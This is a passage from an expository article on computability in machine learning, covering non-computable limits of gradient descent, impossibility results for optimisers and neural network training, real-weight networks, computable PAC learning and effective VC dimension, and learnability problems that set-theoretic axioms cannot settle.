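For non-convex losses, theorems often guarantee only that the parameters keep returning close to some point, called a cluster point, not that they converge. Cluster points can be harder to compute than limits. If a program generates a convergent sequence, a machine with a halting oracle can compute the limit. But Brattka reports that Stéphane Le Roux and Martin Ziegler (2008) found a computable sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 with no cluster point that such a machine can compute.

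A loss is strongly convex if its slope increases by at least a fixed amount per unit of x. This gives an explicit rate of convergence. Weight decay, a common technique that adds a multiple of x² to the loss, makes any convex loss strongly convex. If we add 0.01x² to f and use a step size of 1/2.02, each step divides x by at least 1.01. After 1,000 steps x is below 1/20,000, and its limit is 0.

Weight decay restores computability here by changing the limit from ξ to 0. If we instead add λ(x − 1)², which pulls x back towards its starting point, there is one minimiser for each λ > 0, and it is computable. But these minimisers converge to ξ as λ shrinks to 0. So a limit can be computable at every setting of a parameter such as λ, even though the limit of those limits is non-computable.

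Rounding to a fixed precision leaves only finitely many possible values between 0 and 1, so any limit must be one of them. This is a special case of the theorem about bounded description lengths. Suppose we round x to the nearest multiple of 1/1024 after each step in the example with programs A, B and C. Gradient descent then stops at 513/1024, or about 0.501, because the next step is less than half of 1/1024 and rounding cancels it. The loss there is only 0.00003, but x is about four times the true limit of 1/8.

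More digits would help, but no program can compute how many are enough for the full Specker sequence. Boche and colleagues prove a related result in their work on classification and whole-number weights. If a function of a real number is non-computable, no program can decide for every input whether rounding the input to a whole number changes the function's value by less than a small fixed amount.

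### Minimising over one coordinate at a time

A common way to minimise a loss over several variables is to minimise over one variable at a time, holding the others fixed, and to cycle through the variables repeatedly. Boche, Pohl and Poor give two examples where this leads to non-computability even though the loss has computable minimisers. In both, the loss is a function of two variables, x₁ and x₂, and is convex in each separately.

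In one example, the best x₁ is −1 when x₂ is positive and 1 when x₂ is negative. When x₂ is 0, every x₁ from −1 to 1 is equally good. The best x₁ therefore jumps as x₂ passes through 0, but a computable function of a real number cannot jump. So no program can take approximations of x₂ and return a best x₁ for every x₂, even if we allow any fixed error smaller than 1.

The limit in this example is computable as long as we choose a computable x₁ for the case x₂ = 0. The best x₂ is 0 for every x₁, so the method finishes within two sweeps. A program can carry out both sweeps from any particular starting value that we know is positive. The non-computability comes from requiring one program to handle every value of x₂, and is unrelated to convergence.

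The other example uses a two-sided version of the loss f. Let g(x₁) be the sum over n of 1/2ⁿ times the squared distance from x₁ to the interval between −ξₙ and ξₙ. The loss is g(x₁) plus x₂² times a positive factor, which grows with x₁ when x₂ is positive and shrinks with x₁ when x₂ is negative. The minimisers are the points with x₂ = 0 and x₁ between −ξ and ξ.

With exact minimisation, the method can converge to the computable point (0, 0), although Boche, Pohl and Poor conclude that it always converges to one of the end points, (−ξ, 0) or (ξ, 0), neither of which is computable. Suppose x₂ starts at 1. The best x₁ is then a single computable number below −ξ. The best x₂ is exactly 0 for every x₁, so the extra term vanishes after the first sweep, and every x₁ from −ξ to ξ is equally good on the next. If the method breaks ties by taking the middle of the interval, it moves to (0, 0) and stays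 there.

The conclusion holds for some other ways of breaking ties, such as choosing the best value closest to the current x₁. The method then jumps to −ξ in a single step that no program can carry out, so this is not a case of computable hypotheses converging to a non-computable limit.

Their proof does show that as x₂ approaches 0 through positive values, the best x₁ approaches −ξ. This gives an example if we change the method slightly. Suppose each sweep minimises over x₁ but only halves x₂. Then x₂ never reaches 0, so at every stage the best x₁ is unique and therefore computable. These values converge to −ξ, which is not computable.

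### Solving every problem with one program

Many impossibility results about optimisation concern a program that must solve every problem in a family. In *Computability of Optimizers*, Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) prove a general theorem of this kind and apply it to neural networks, investment portfolios, communication channels and linear programs.

A simple example is the problem of choosing x between −1 and 1 to make xy as large as possible for a given real number y. The best x is 1 if y is positive and −1 if y is negative, and any x will do if y is 0. No program that reads approximations of y can always return an x within 0.5 of a best one. If such a program existed and read the approximations 0, 0, 0 and so on, it would have to answer after finitely many of them. Those are also valid approximations of some tiny positive number and some tiny negative number, so its answer would have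 to be within 0.5 of both 1 and −1, which is impossible.

Yet for each y, either 1 or −1 is a best x. The largest value of xy is |y|, which is computable from y. If y is tiny, choosing the wrong x makes xy only slightly smaller than its maximum. Ties cause the same problem for AIXI, and in both cases accepting nearly optimal choices solves it.

The theorem about neural networks concerns a small network with nine adjustable weights, three inputs, and three ReLU neurons whose outputs it adds up. Lee and colleagues prove that no program can return, for every data set of 14 or more examples, weights that minimise the squared error, or even weights within a distance of 4 of such a minimum.

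This does not show that any particular training run has a non-computable limit. The conditions for a minimum in this problem are polynomial equations and inequalities. If such a system has computable coefficients and a real solution, it also has a computable solution. So for each data set of computable numbers that has best weights, some best weights are computable. If the data are exact fractions, a program can find them using the logician Alfred Tarski's algorithm for real algebra. The program in the theorem has to work from approximations, and it may never be able to tell from these whether two numbers are equal.

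Lee and colleagues also point out that their result concerns the weights, not the function the network computes. Very different weights can give the same function, for example when ReLU neurons are rescaled.

They conclude that if an iterative method converges to a best solution for every problem in a family covered by their theorem, no computable stopping rule can determine for all of them when the current answer is close enough. One such method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which finds the best way to use a noisy communication channel. According to Boche, Pohl and Poor, researchers had looked for such a rule since the algorithm's invention, until a proof showed that none exists. The loss f is a stronger case in one respect, because even a single problem with a single starting point has no computable stopping rule for the parameter.

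Boche and colleagues prove a similar theorem about recovering a network from examples of its behaviour. For any architecture with at least three neurons in its first hidden layer, any fixed number of examples, and any learning algorithm, there is a network with computable weights that the algorithm fails to recover, whichever examples it receives. The algorithm doesn't even find different weights that compute the same function. The target is computable by assumption, so the theorem again shows that no single method works for all targets.

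The result also depends on requiring an exact answer. Boche and colleagues show that an algorithm exists if the learner may miss each training label by a small fixed amount, but it searches through possible networks and would be far too slow to use.

### Networks with real weights

In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks whose weights are fractions compute exactly the functions that Turing machines compute. If the weights can be arbitrary real numbers, represented exactly, a network with enough time can answer any yes-or-no question about finite strings, including whether a program halts.

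The extra power comes from information stored in the weights. Let w be the number whose ith digit in base 4 is 1 if program i stops and 3 if it runs forever. For programs A to E, the digits are 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, so w is about 0.343. To read the first digit, a neuron computes 4w − 2, then sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The output is 0 if the digit is 1, and 1 if the digit is 3. Subtracting 1 plus twice this output from 4w removes the digit, and the network can repeat these steps to read the next one. The output of round i shows whether program i runs forever.

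Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem doesn't show how a network could acquire such a weight, so Davis's objection to hypercomputers applies here too. Gradient descent can supply the weight, but only in the limit. Starting with 1 and subtracting 2/4ⁱ when program i stops gives a decreasing sequence of fractions that converges to w. If we build the loss f from these fractions instead of the ξₙ, gradient descent from x = 1 converges to w. If the network above uses the current x as its weight, its answer for each program i depends continuously on x, and once x is close enough to w, the answer is exactly right and stays right. The network has a fixed size, a program generates all its training data, and its function converges pointwise to a non-computable one.

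This does not conflict with the theorem about networks of fixed size and precision, because the weight needs more and more digits as training continues. Each base-4 digit takes two bits, so a weight with only 32 bits after the binary point has room for 16 digits, enough to answer the question for the first 16 programs on the list.

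## Statistical learning: computable learners and undecidable learnability

Statistical learning theory studies how many random examples a learner needs before its hypothesis is probably close to the best available. Its standard definitions allow a learner to be any function from data to hypotheses, computable or not. A class of functions can therefore count as learnable even though no program learns it, and a learner can return a non-computable function without approaching it through computable ones.

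### PAC learning and the VC dimension

Leslie Valiant introduced the main framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. The learner receives random examples, each an input with a label 0 or 1, from a distribution it does not know. We fix a class of functions in advance. A learner PAC-learns the class if, for every required accuracy and confidence, there is a number of examples that is enough for every distribution. After that many examples, the error rate of its hypothesis must, with the required confidence, be within the required accuracy of the lowest in the class.

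For example, let the inputs be the fractions between 0 and 1, and let the class consist of the cuts, which label a fraction q with 1 if q is greater than some real number r and with 0 otherwise. If the labels come from a cut, a learner can return the cut at the largest fraction it has seen with the label 0, or at 0 if there is none. With 459 examples, its error rate is at most 1% with a probability of at least 99%, whatever the distribution and the true r. The returned cut mislabels only fractions between itself and r, so its error rate exceeds 1% only if every example missed a stretch ending at r that has a probability of at least 1%. The chance of that is at most 0.99⁴⁵⁹, which is less than 0.01.

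If the labels are noisy, the learner can return the cut that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. This method is called empirical risk minimisation, and it works for many other classes.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that the functions in a class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for cuts, because any one fraction can get either label, but no cut gives 1 to the smaller of two fractions and 0 to the larger. According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), when the inputs are points in space, classifiers with linear boundaries have a smaller VC dimension than those with quadratic boundaries, and the class of all classifiers with polynomial boundaries has infinite VC dimension.

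Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1989 that a class is PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The class of all functions has infinite VC dimension, so it is not PAC-learnable. Nearest-neighbour methods approach the lowest possible error for every distribution, but no single number of examples is enough to get close to that error for all distributions.

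### A class containing only the halting function

Suppose a class contains only the halting function. The class has VC dimension 0, because no input can get both labels. A learner that always returns the halting function, which is non-computable, PAC-learns this class without any examples, since its error always equals the lowest in the class.

This class is a counterexample to Zhao's claim that PAC learnability implies computable output hypotheses. Zhao's definitions allow a class to contain arbitrary functions with values 0 and 1. The claim is true if a learner must be a program that returns programs, as in Valiant's version, but that requirement already assumes computability.

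Even for such learners, each hypothesis must be computable, but the limit of the hypotheses need not be. For example, the learner for cuts returns only cuts at fractions. If the labels come from the cut at the non-computable number ξ of the previous section, and every fraction has a positive probability, its hypotheses converge pointwise to that cut with probability 1.

### Requiring the learner to be a program

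In *On Learnability with Computable Learners*, Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2020) defined computable PAC learning, in which the learner is a program that halts on every finite set of examples and returns a program that halts on every input. They showed that a finite VC dimension no longer guarantees learnability under this definition.

In one of their classes, the function fᵢ is 1 at 2i, also 1 at 2i + 1 if program i stops, and 0 everywhere else. Each fᵢ is 1 at no more than two points, so a trivial program computes it, and the class has VC dimension 1. But no program can learn the class if it has to return members of the class.

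To see why, suppose such a program existed and m examples were enough for it to get within 1/2 of the lowest error with confidence above 1/2. We could then find out whether program i stops by giving the learner m copies of the example "2i has label 1". A distribution that always produces this example would certainly give the learner these data, and fᵢ has no error under it. The learner must therefore return a function that is 1 at 2i, and fᵢ is the only one in the class. Its value at 2i + 1 shows whether program i stops. The same m works for every i, so this procedure would compute the halting function.

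The difficulty disappears if the learner may return functions outside the class. It can then consider all functions with at most two 1s. These functions give only finitely many different labelings of the inputs in the data, so a program can try every labeling and return a function with the fewest mistakes.

In *Open Problem* (2021), Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues asked whether there is a class of computable functions with finite VC dimension that no program can learn, even if the program may return any computable function. Sterkenburg (2022) proved that there is one in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*. The class consists, in essence, of the halting guesses g₁, g₂, g₃, …, where gₛ(i) is 1 if program i stops within s steps. Its VC dimension is 1 because labels change only from 0 to 1 as s grows. If program A stops before program B, for example, no guess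 gives 0 to A and 1 to B.

The proof turns a learner into a program that finds labellings no function in the class can produce. Suppose a program learns the class, and m examples are enough to bring its error below 1/8 with confidence above 6/7 whenever the labels come from a member of the class. Take any 2m inputs and make them equally likely. The m examples cover at most half of them, so if the labels are chosen by coin tosses, the learner is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs on average. At least one labelling must therefore make its error 1/8 or more with probability at least 1/7. A program can find such a labelling by running the learner on every possible set of examples for every labelling. No function in the class gives these labels, because if one did, the learner would succeed on them.

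So there would be a program W that takes any 2m inputs and returns labels that no halting guess gives them. But we can write 2m programs, each of which runs W on the list of all 2m programs, stops if W labels it 1, and runs forever otherwise. From some stage on, every halting guess gives these programs the labels that W returned, which is a contradiction. So no program learns the class. The same argument shows that no program learns the class that contains only the halting function.

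The proof relies on the learner halting on all data, including data that no function in the class fits. If we guarantee that the labels come from a halting guess, a program can learn the class by trying g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on and returning the first one that fits. Agarwal and colleagues proved that this works for any class with a finite VC dimension whose functions a program can list. On data that no function in the class fits, the search never ends.

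### The effective VC dimension

Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Find a witness or shatter*, based their definition of effective VC dimension on the program W. The effective VC dimension of a class is the smallest k for which a program, given any k + 1 inputs, can find labels that no function in the class gives them. The ordinary VC dimension requires only that such labels exist. They proved that a program allowed to return functions outside a class can learn that class exactly when the class's effective VC dimension is finite.

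Sterkenburg's argument proves one direction. For the other, suppose a program can find, for any k + 1 inputs, labels that no function in the class produces. Delle Rose and colleagues enlarge the class with every finite table that avoids these labels on all groups of k + 1 inputs before its last 1. The enlarged class has a VC dimension of at most k + 1. If the largest input in the data is M, the learner has to consider only the tables whose 1s all lie at or below M. There are finitely many of these, so it can check each one and return one with the fewest mistakes.

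| Class | VC dimension | Effective VC dimension | Can a program learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cuts | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Only the cut at ξ | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| The functions fᵢ | 1 | 1 | Yes, but not by returning only members |
| The halting guesses | 1 | Infinite | No |
| Only the halting function | 0 | Infinite | No |
| All finite tables | Infinite | Infinite | No |

The two classes that each contain a single non-computable function behave differently. Without any information about ξ, a program given two fractions can rule out labeling the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0. The halting function has no similar pattern that a program could use.

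Kattermann and Krapp (2025) conjecture in *Recursively Enumerably Representable Classes and Computable Versions of the Fundamental Theorem* that no class containing a non-computable function is learnable in this sense. The class of cuts refutes this, because it contains the cut at every real number and still has an effective VC dimension of 1. Their theorems do not depend on the conjecture. One shows that the effective VC dimension can take any value from the ordinary VC dimension upwards, including infinity, even for a class whose functions a program can list.

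When the learner must return members of the class, Sterkenburg proved that a program can learn the class with a computable bound on the number of examples it needs exactly when the VC dimension is finite and a program can carry out empirical risk minimisation for the class. He asked whether requiring the bound to be computable was an extra restriction. Delle Rose and colleagues showed that it is, by constructing a class that a program can learn while returning only its members, although no computable function bounds the number of examples that any such program needs. This is the same phenomenon as convergence with no computable rate.

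Another relaxation of the definition lets the number of examples depend on which function in the class the learner is compared with. Kattermann and Krapp prove that a program can then learn any class whose functions a program can list, whatever its VC dimension. The learner scores each function by its mistakes plus a penalty that grows with its position in the list, and returns the function with the lowest score. The search ends because the penalty alone eventually exceeds the first function's score. The class of all computable functions is still not learnable, which matches Gold's negative result.

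Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2025), in *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning*, extended the theory to more than two labels using a computable version of the Natarajan dimension. The Natarajan dimension is the largest number of inputs for which there are two labellings, different at every input, such that for any subset, some function in the class follows one labelling on that subset and the other on the rest. The computable version requires a program that finds a combination of the two labellings that no function in the class produces. If the set of labels is finite, a program can learn a class exactly when the computable dimension is finite. With infinitely many labels, this condition is still necessary.

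Brattka and Chirache (2026), in *Uniform Computability of PAC Learning*, asked how hard it is to find a learner given the class. They consider closed classes, which contain every pointwise limit of their members. Closing a class does not change its VC dimension, but it can add non-computable functions. Closing the class of halting guesses adds exactly one function, the halting function. If the labels come from the halting function, it is the only member of the closed class that makes no errors.

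Suppose a program can list the finite beginnings of the functions in a closed class, and a bound on the class's VC dimension is known. Brattka and Chirache prove that finding a learner that returns only functions in the class is then exactly as hard as taking limits, so a machine with a halting oracle can run such a learner.

They also construct a class of this kind, with VC dimension 1, that no computable learner can learn, even if the learner may return functions outside the class. Any learner for this class could be used as an oracle to compute a complete, consistent extension of the axioms of arithmetic. Random choices do not help the learner, because no program that tosses coins can compute such an extension with positive probability.

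### Do natural classes show the gap?

All these counterexamples refer to a numbering of programs, and Akbari and Harrison-Trainor (2025) argue in *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* that this is unavoidable. The functions fᵢ would not come up in image classification. Which functions the class contains also depends on an arbitrary choice of numbering, whereas the class of half-planes is the same under any numbering.

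"Natural" has no formal definition, so Akbari and Harrison-Trainor test what happens when all programs have access to the same oracle. The definition of a class then gives a class for each oracle. Two oracles are equally strong if a machine with either one can compute the other, and Akbari and Harrison-Trainor require that equally strong oracles always give the same class. Machines with equally strong oracles can compute the same half-planes. But program number 17 may stop with one oracle and run forever with the other, so the functions fᵢ can differ.

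They prove that if such a class is PAC-learnable with every oracle, and a program with the oracle can always list the class's functions, then there is some oracle b such that, for every oracle at least as strong as b, a program with that oracle learns the class.

The proof uses the smallest number of mistakes that a function in the class makes on a fixed set of examples. This number may vary with the oracle, but a theorem of Donald Martin implies that it stops varying once the oracle is strong enough. The oracle b stores the final number for every set of examples. A learner with access to b looks up the number for its examples and searches the list of functions until it finds one that achieves it.

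The theorem does not supply an ordinary program for any particular class, because b may be non-computable. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor give a heuristic argument for ordinary programs, based on the observation that proofs about natural classes usually remain valid when every program has the same oracle. They also construct a class that meets the invariance condition and is learnable with every oracle, but that no program with a strong oracle can learn by returning only members. A program with the oracle cannot list that class, and they concede that it would not look natural to a learning theorist. The result is good evidence that the gap will rarely appear in practice, at least for classes that a program can list.

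### A learning problem that the axioms cannot settle

Agarwal and colleagues introduced computable learners in response to *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019), by Shai Ben-David, Pavel Hrubeš, Shay Moran, Amir Shpilka and Amir Yehudayoff. In that paper's problem, the learner sees random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn from an unknown distribution that gives all its probability to finitely many numbers. The learner must return a finite set of numbers whose total probability is at least 2/3. It must succeed at least 2/3 of the time, using a number of examples that does not depend on the distribution.

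The learner has to include numbers it has not seen, because the distribution may be spread evenly over a million times as many numbers as there are examples. If the data were whole numbers, the learner could return every number from 1 to the largest one seen. Three examples would be enough, since the chance that all three fall short is at most (2/3)³, or about 0.30.

A learner may exist even for the real numbers, where infinitely many lie below any given one. Whether it does depends on how many real numbers there are. Set theorists call the size of a countably infinite set ℵ₀, the next larger size ℵ₁, then ℵ₂, and so on. The real numbers are uncountable, so there are at least ℵ₁ of them. The continuum hypothesis states that there are exactly ℵ₁.

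If the continuum hypothesis is true, we can order the numbers between 0 and 1 so that each has only countably many others before it. For each number z, we fix a list of all the numbers before it. Given a sample, the learner finds the number z in it that comes last in this order. All other numbers in the sample are on z's list, and the learner finds the one, y, that is furthest down. It returns z and everything on z's list down to y, which is a finite set containing the whole sample.

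Seventeen examples are enough. The returned set depends on only two of them, and there are 136 ways to choose two out of seventeen. If the set for a given pair has probability below 2/3, the chance that the other fifteen examples all fall inside it is below (2/3)¹⁵, or about 0.0023. The total chance of failure is therefore less than 136 × 0.0023, or about 0.31.

The learner compresses the sample to two numbers, from which a fixed rule recovers a finite set containing all the others. Every successful learner gives a compression rule of some kind. Suppose that a learner succeeds with 17 examples, and take any 26 numbers, all equally likely. For some sample of 17, the learner must return a set with at least two thirds of the 26 numbers, so at least 18, and one of these, x, was not in the sample. If we discard x, we can still recover a finite set that contains it by running the learner on every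 possible sample from the other 25 numbers and collecting everything it returns. So any 26 numbers include 25 that determine a finite set containing the remaining one.

Whether such a rule exists depends only on the size of the set of numbers. Suppose a rule could, for any two numbers, recover one from the other. Choose infinitely many numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. Together, the finite sets that the rule gives for them contain only countably many numbers. If the whole set is uncountable, some number y, different from all the aₙ, is in none of these finite sets. The rule must then recover every aₙ from y, which is impossible because its set for y is finite. So keeping one number out of two works only for countable sets. Keeping two out of three works for sets of size up to ℵ₁, three out of four for sets of size up to ℵ₂, and so on.

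A learner therefore exists exactly when the number of real numbers is ℵₙ for some positive integer n. The standard axioms of mathematics, ZFC, do not settle whether this is true. Kurt Gödel proved that they cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, and Paul Cohen's 1963 method shows that they are also consistent with there being more real numbers than any such ℵₙ. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent.

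The set theorist Klaas Pieter Hart replied in 2019 that no compression rule for the real numbers is Borel measurable. Measurability lets us assign probabilities to what a function does, and in practice every function defined by an explicit formula or algorithm on the real numbers satisfies it. If we choose three numbers at random between 0 and 1, a measurable rule assigns a finite set to any two of them, and the third falls into that set with probability zero. So with probability 1, the rule cannot recover any of the three from the other two. The same argument works for 26 numbers.

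A program that reads its examples digit by digit would give a measurable rule, even if it had an oracle. So no program can solve this learning problem, however many real numbers there are. The axioms leave open whether there is a learner that no one could run.

Non-measurable learners are also a problem in ordinary PAC learning when there are uncountably many inputs, because the VC dimension theorem then needs an extra condition. In *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, de Arruda Campos, Fernandes and de Oliveira Rodrigues (2026) proved from the standard axioms alone that the theorem fails without this condition. Earlier counterexamples had assumed the continuum hypothesis or a weaker axiom.

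The class is a growing chain of sets of numbers between 0 and 1, together with the empty set and the whole interval. Each set in the chain has probability zero, but their union is so large that every measurable set containing it has probability 1. The learner returns the smallest set in the chain that contains every example labeled 1, and returns the whole interval only if one of these examples lies outside the union. If every number has the label 1 and all the examples fall in the union, the learner returns a set of probability zero. It then fits all its data but has an error rate of 100%, however many examples it receives. Another learner may still work for this class. If there are only countably many inputs, such as the whole numbers or the fractions, every learner is measurable and the problem cannot arise.

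### Undecidable learnability without non-computable functions

An independence result shows that the axioms neither prove nor refute a particular statement. An undecidability result shows that no single program correctly answers every case of a question with infinitely many cases. Neither kind of result implies that any learner returns a non-computable function.

Matthias Caro gave examples of both kinds for PAC learning in 2021. A simplified version of his idea uses one class for each program. The class Cᵢ contains the function that is always 0 and, if program i stops, every finite table. A program can list Cᵢ by listing the function 0, running program i, and adding the tables if it stops. If program i runs forever, the class has a single function and is learnable. If it stops, the class has infinite VC dimension and is not learnable. So no program can take i and decide whether Cᵢ is learnable.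 Yet every function in these classes is computable, and whenever Cᵢ is learnable, a program that always returns the function 0 learns it.

Sterkenburg shows that this situation is typical. If we number the classes by the programs that list them, no algorithm can decide which classes are learnable, under any definition of learnability, unless all of them are or none are. This follows from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide from a program's text whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do.

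Even a procedure that may revise its guesses cannot decide PAC learnability in general. Let Tᵢ contain the function 0 and, for each n such that program i halts on every input from 1 to n, the first n tables in a fixed list of all finite tables. If program i halts on every input, Tᵢ contains all finite tables and is not learnable. Otherwise it contains only finitely many functions and is learnable. A procedure whose guesses settled on the right answer for every Tᵢ would therefore also decide in the limit whether a program halts on every input, which the argument about E(q) rules out.

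These results also imply that, if ZFC proves no false statements about whole numbers, there are infinitely many Cᵢ whose learnability it neither proves nor refutes. Otherwise, a program could decide learnability for every Cᵢ by searching through all proofs and using a table for the finitely many exceptions.

Caro constructed a specific case. In the simplified version, program i searches for a contradiction in ZFC and stops if it finds one. Then Cᵢ is learnable exactly when ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so it cannot prove that Cᵢ is learnable. Yet if ZFC is consistent, Cᵢ contains only the function 0, and the program that always returns 0 learns it without any data.

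Agarwal and colleagues had hoped that computable learners would rule out independence results like those Ben-David and colleagues found. Sterkenburg replies that independence remains, but for a different kind of statement. Whether Cᵢ is learnable is a question about whole numbers, and most philosophers of mathematics think such questions have a definite answer even when the axioms do not settle it. Whether a learner exists for finite sets of real numbers depends on the continuum hypothesis or a weaker form of it, and there is much less agreement that this question has a definite answer.

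Ben-David and colleagues argued from their result that no quantity like the VC dimension can characterise learnability in general. They reasoned that such a quantity should not change between models of set theory that satisfy the axioms, whereas whether their learner exists does. Sterkenburg objects that this argument takes a side in the dispute about the continuum hypothesis. If the hypothesis has a definite truth value, then the learner either exists or does not, and the variation between models reflects only the axioms' failure to settle the question.
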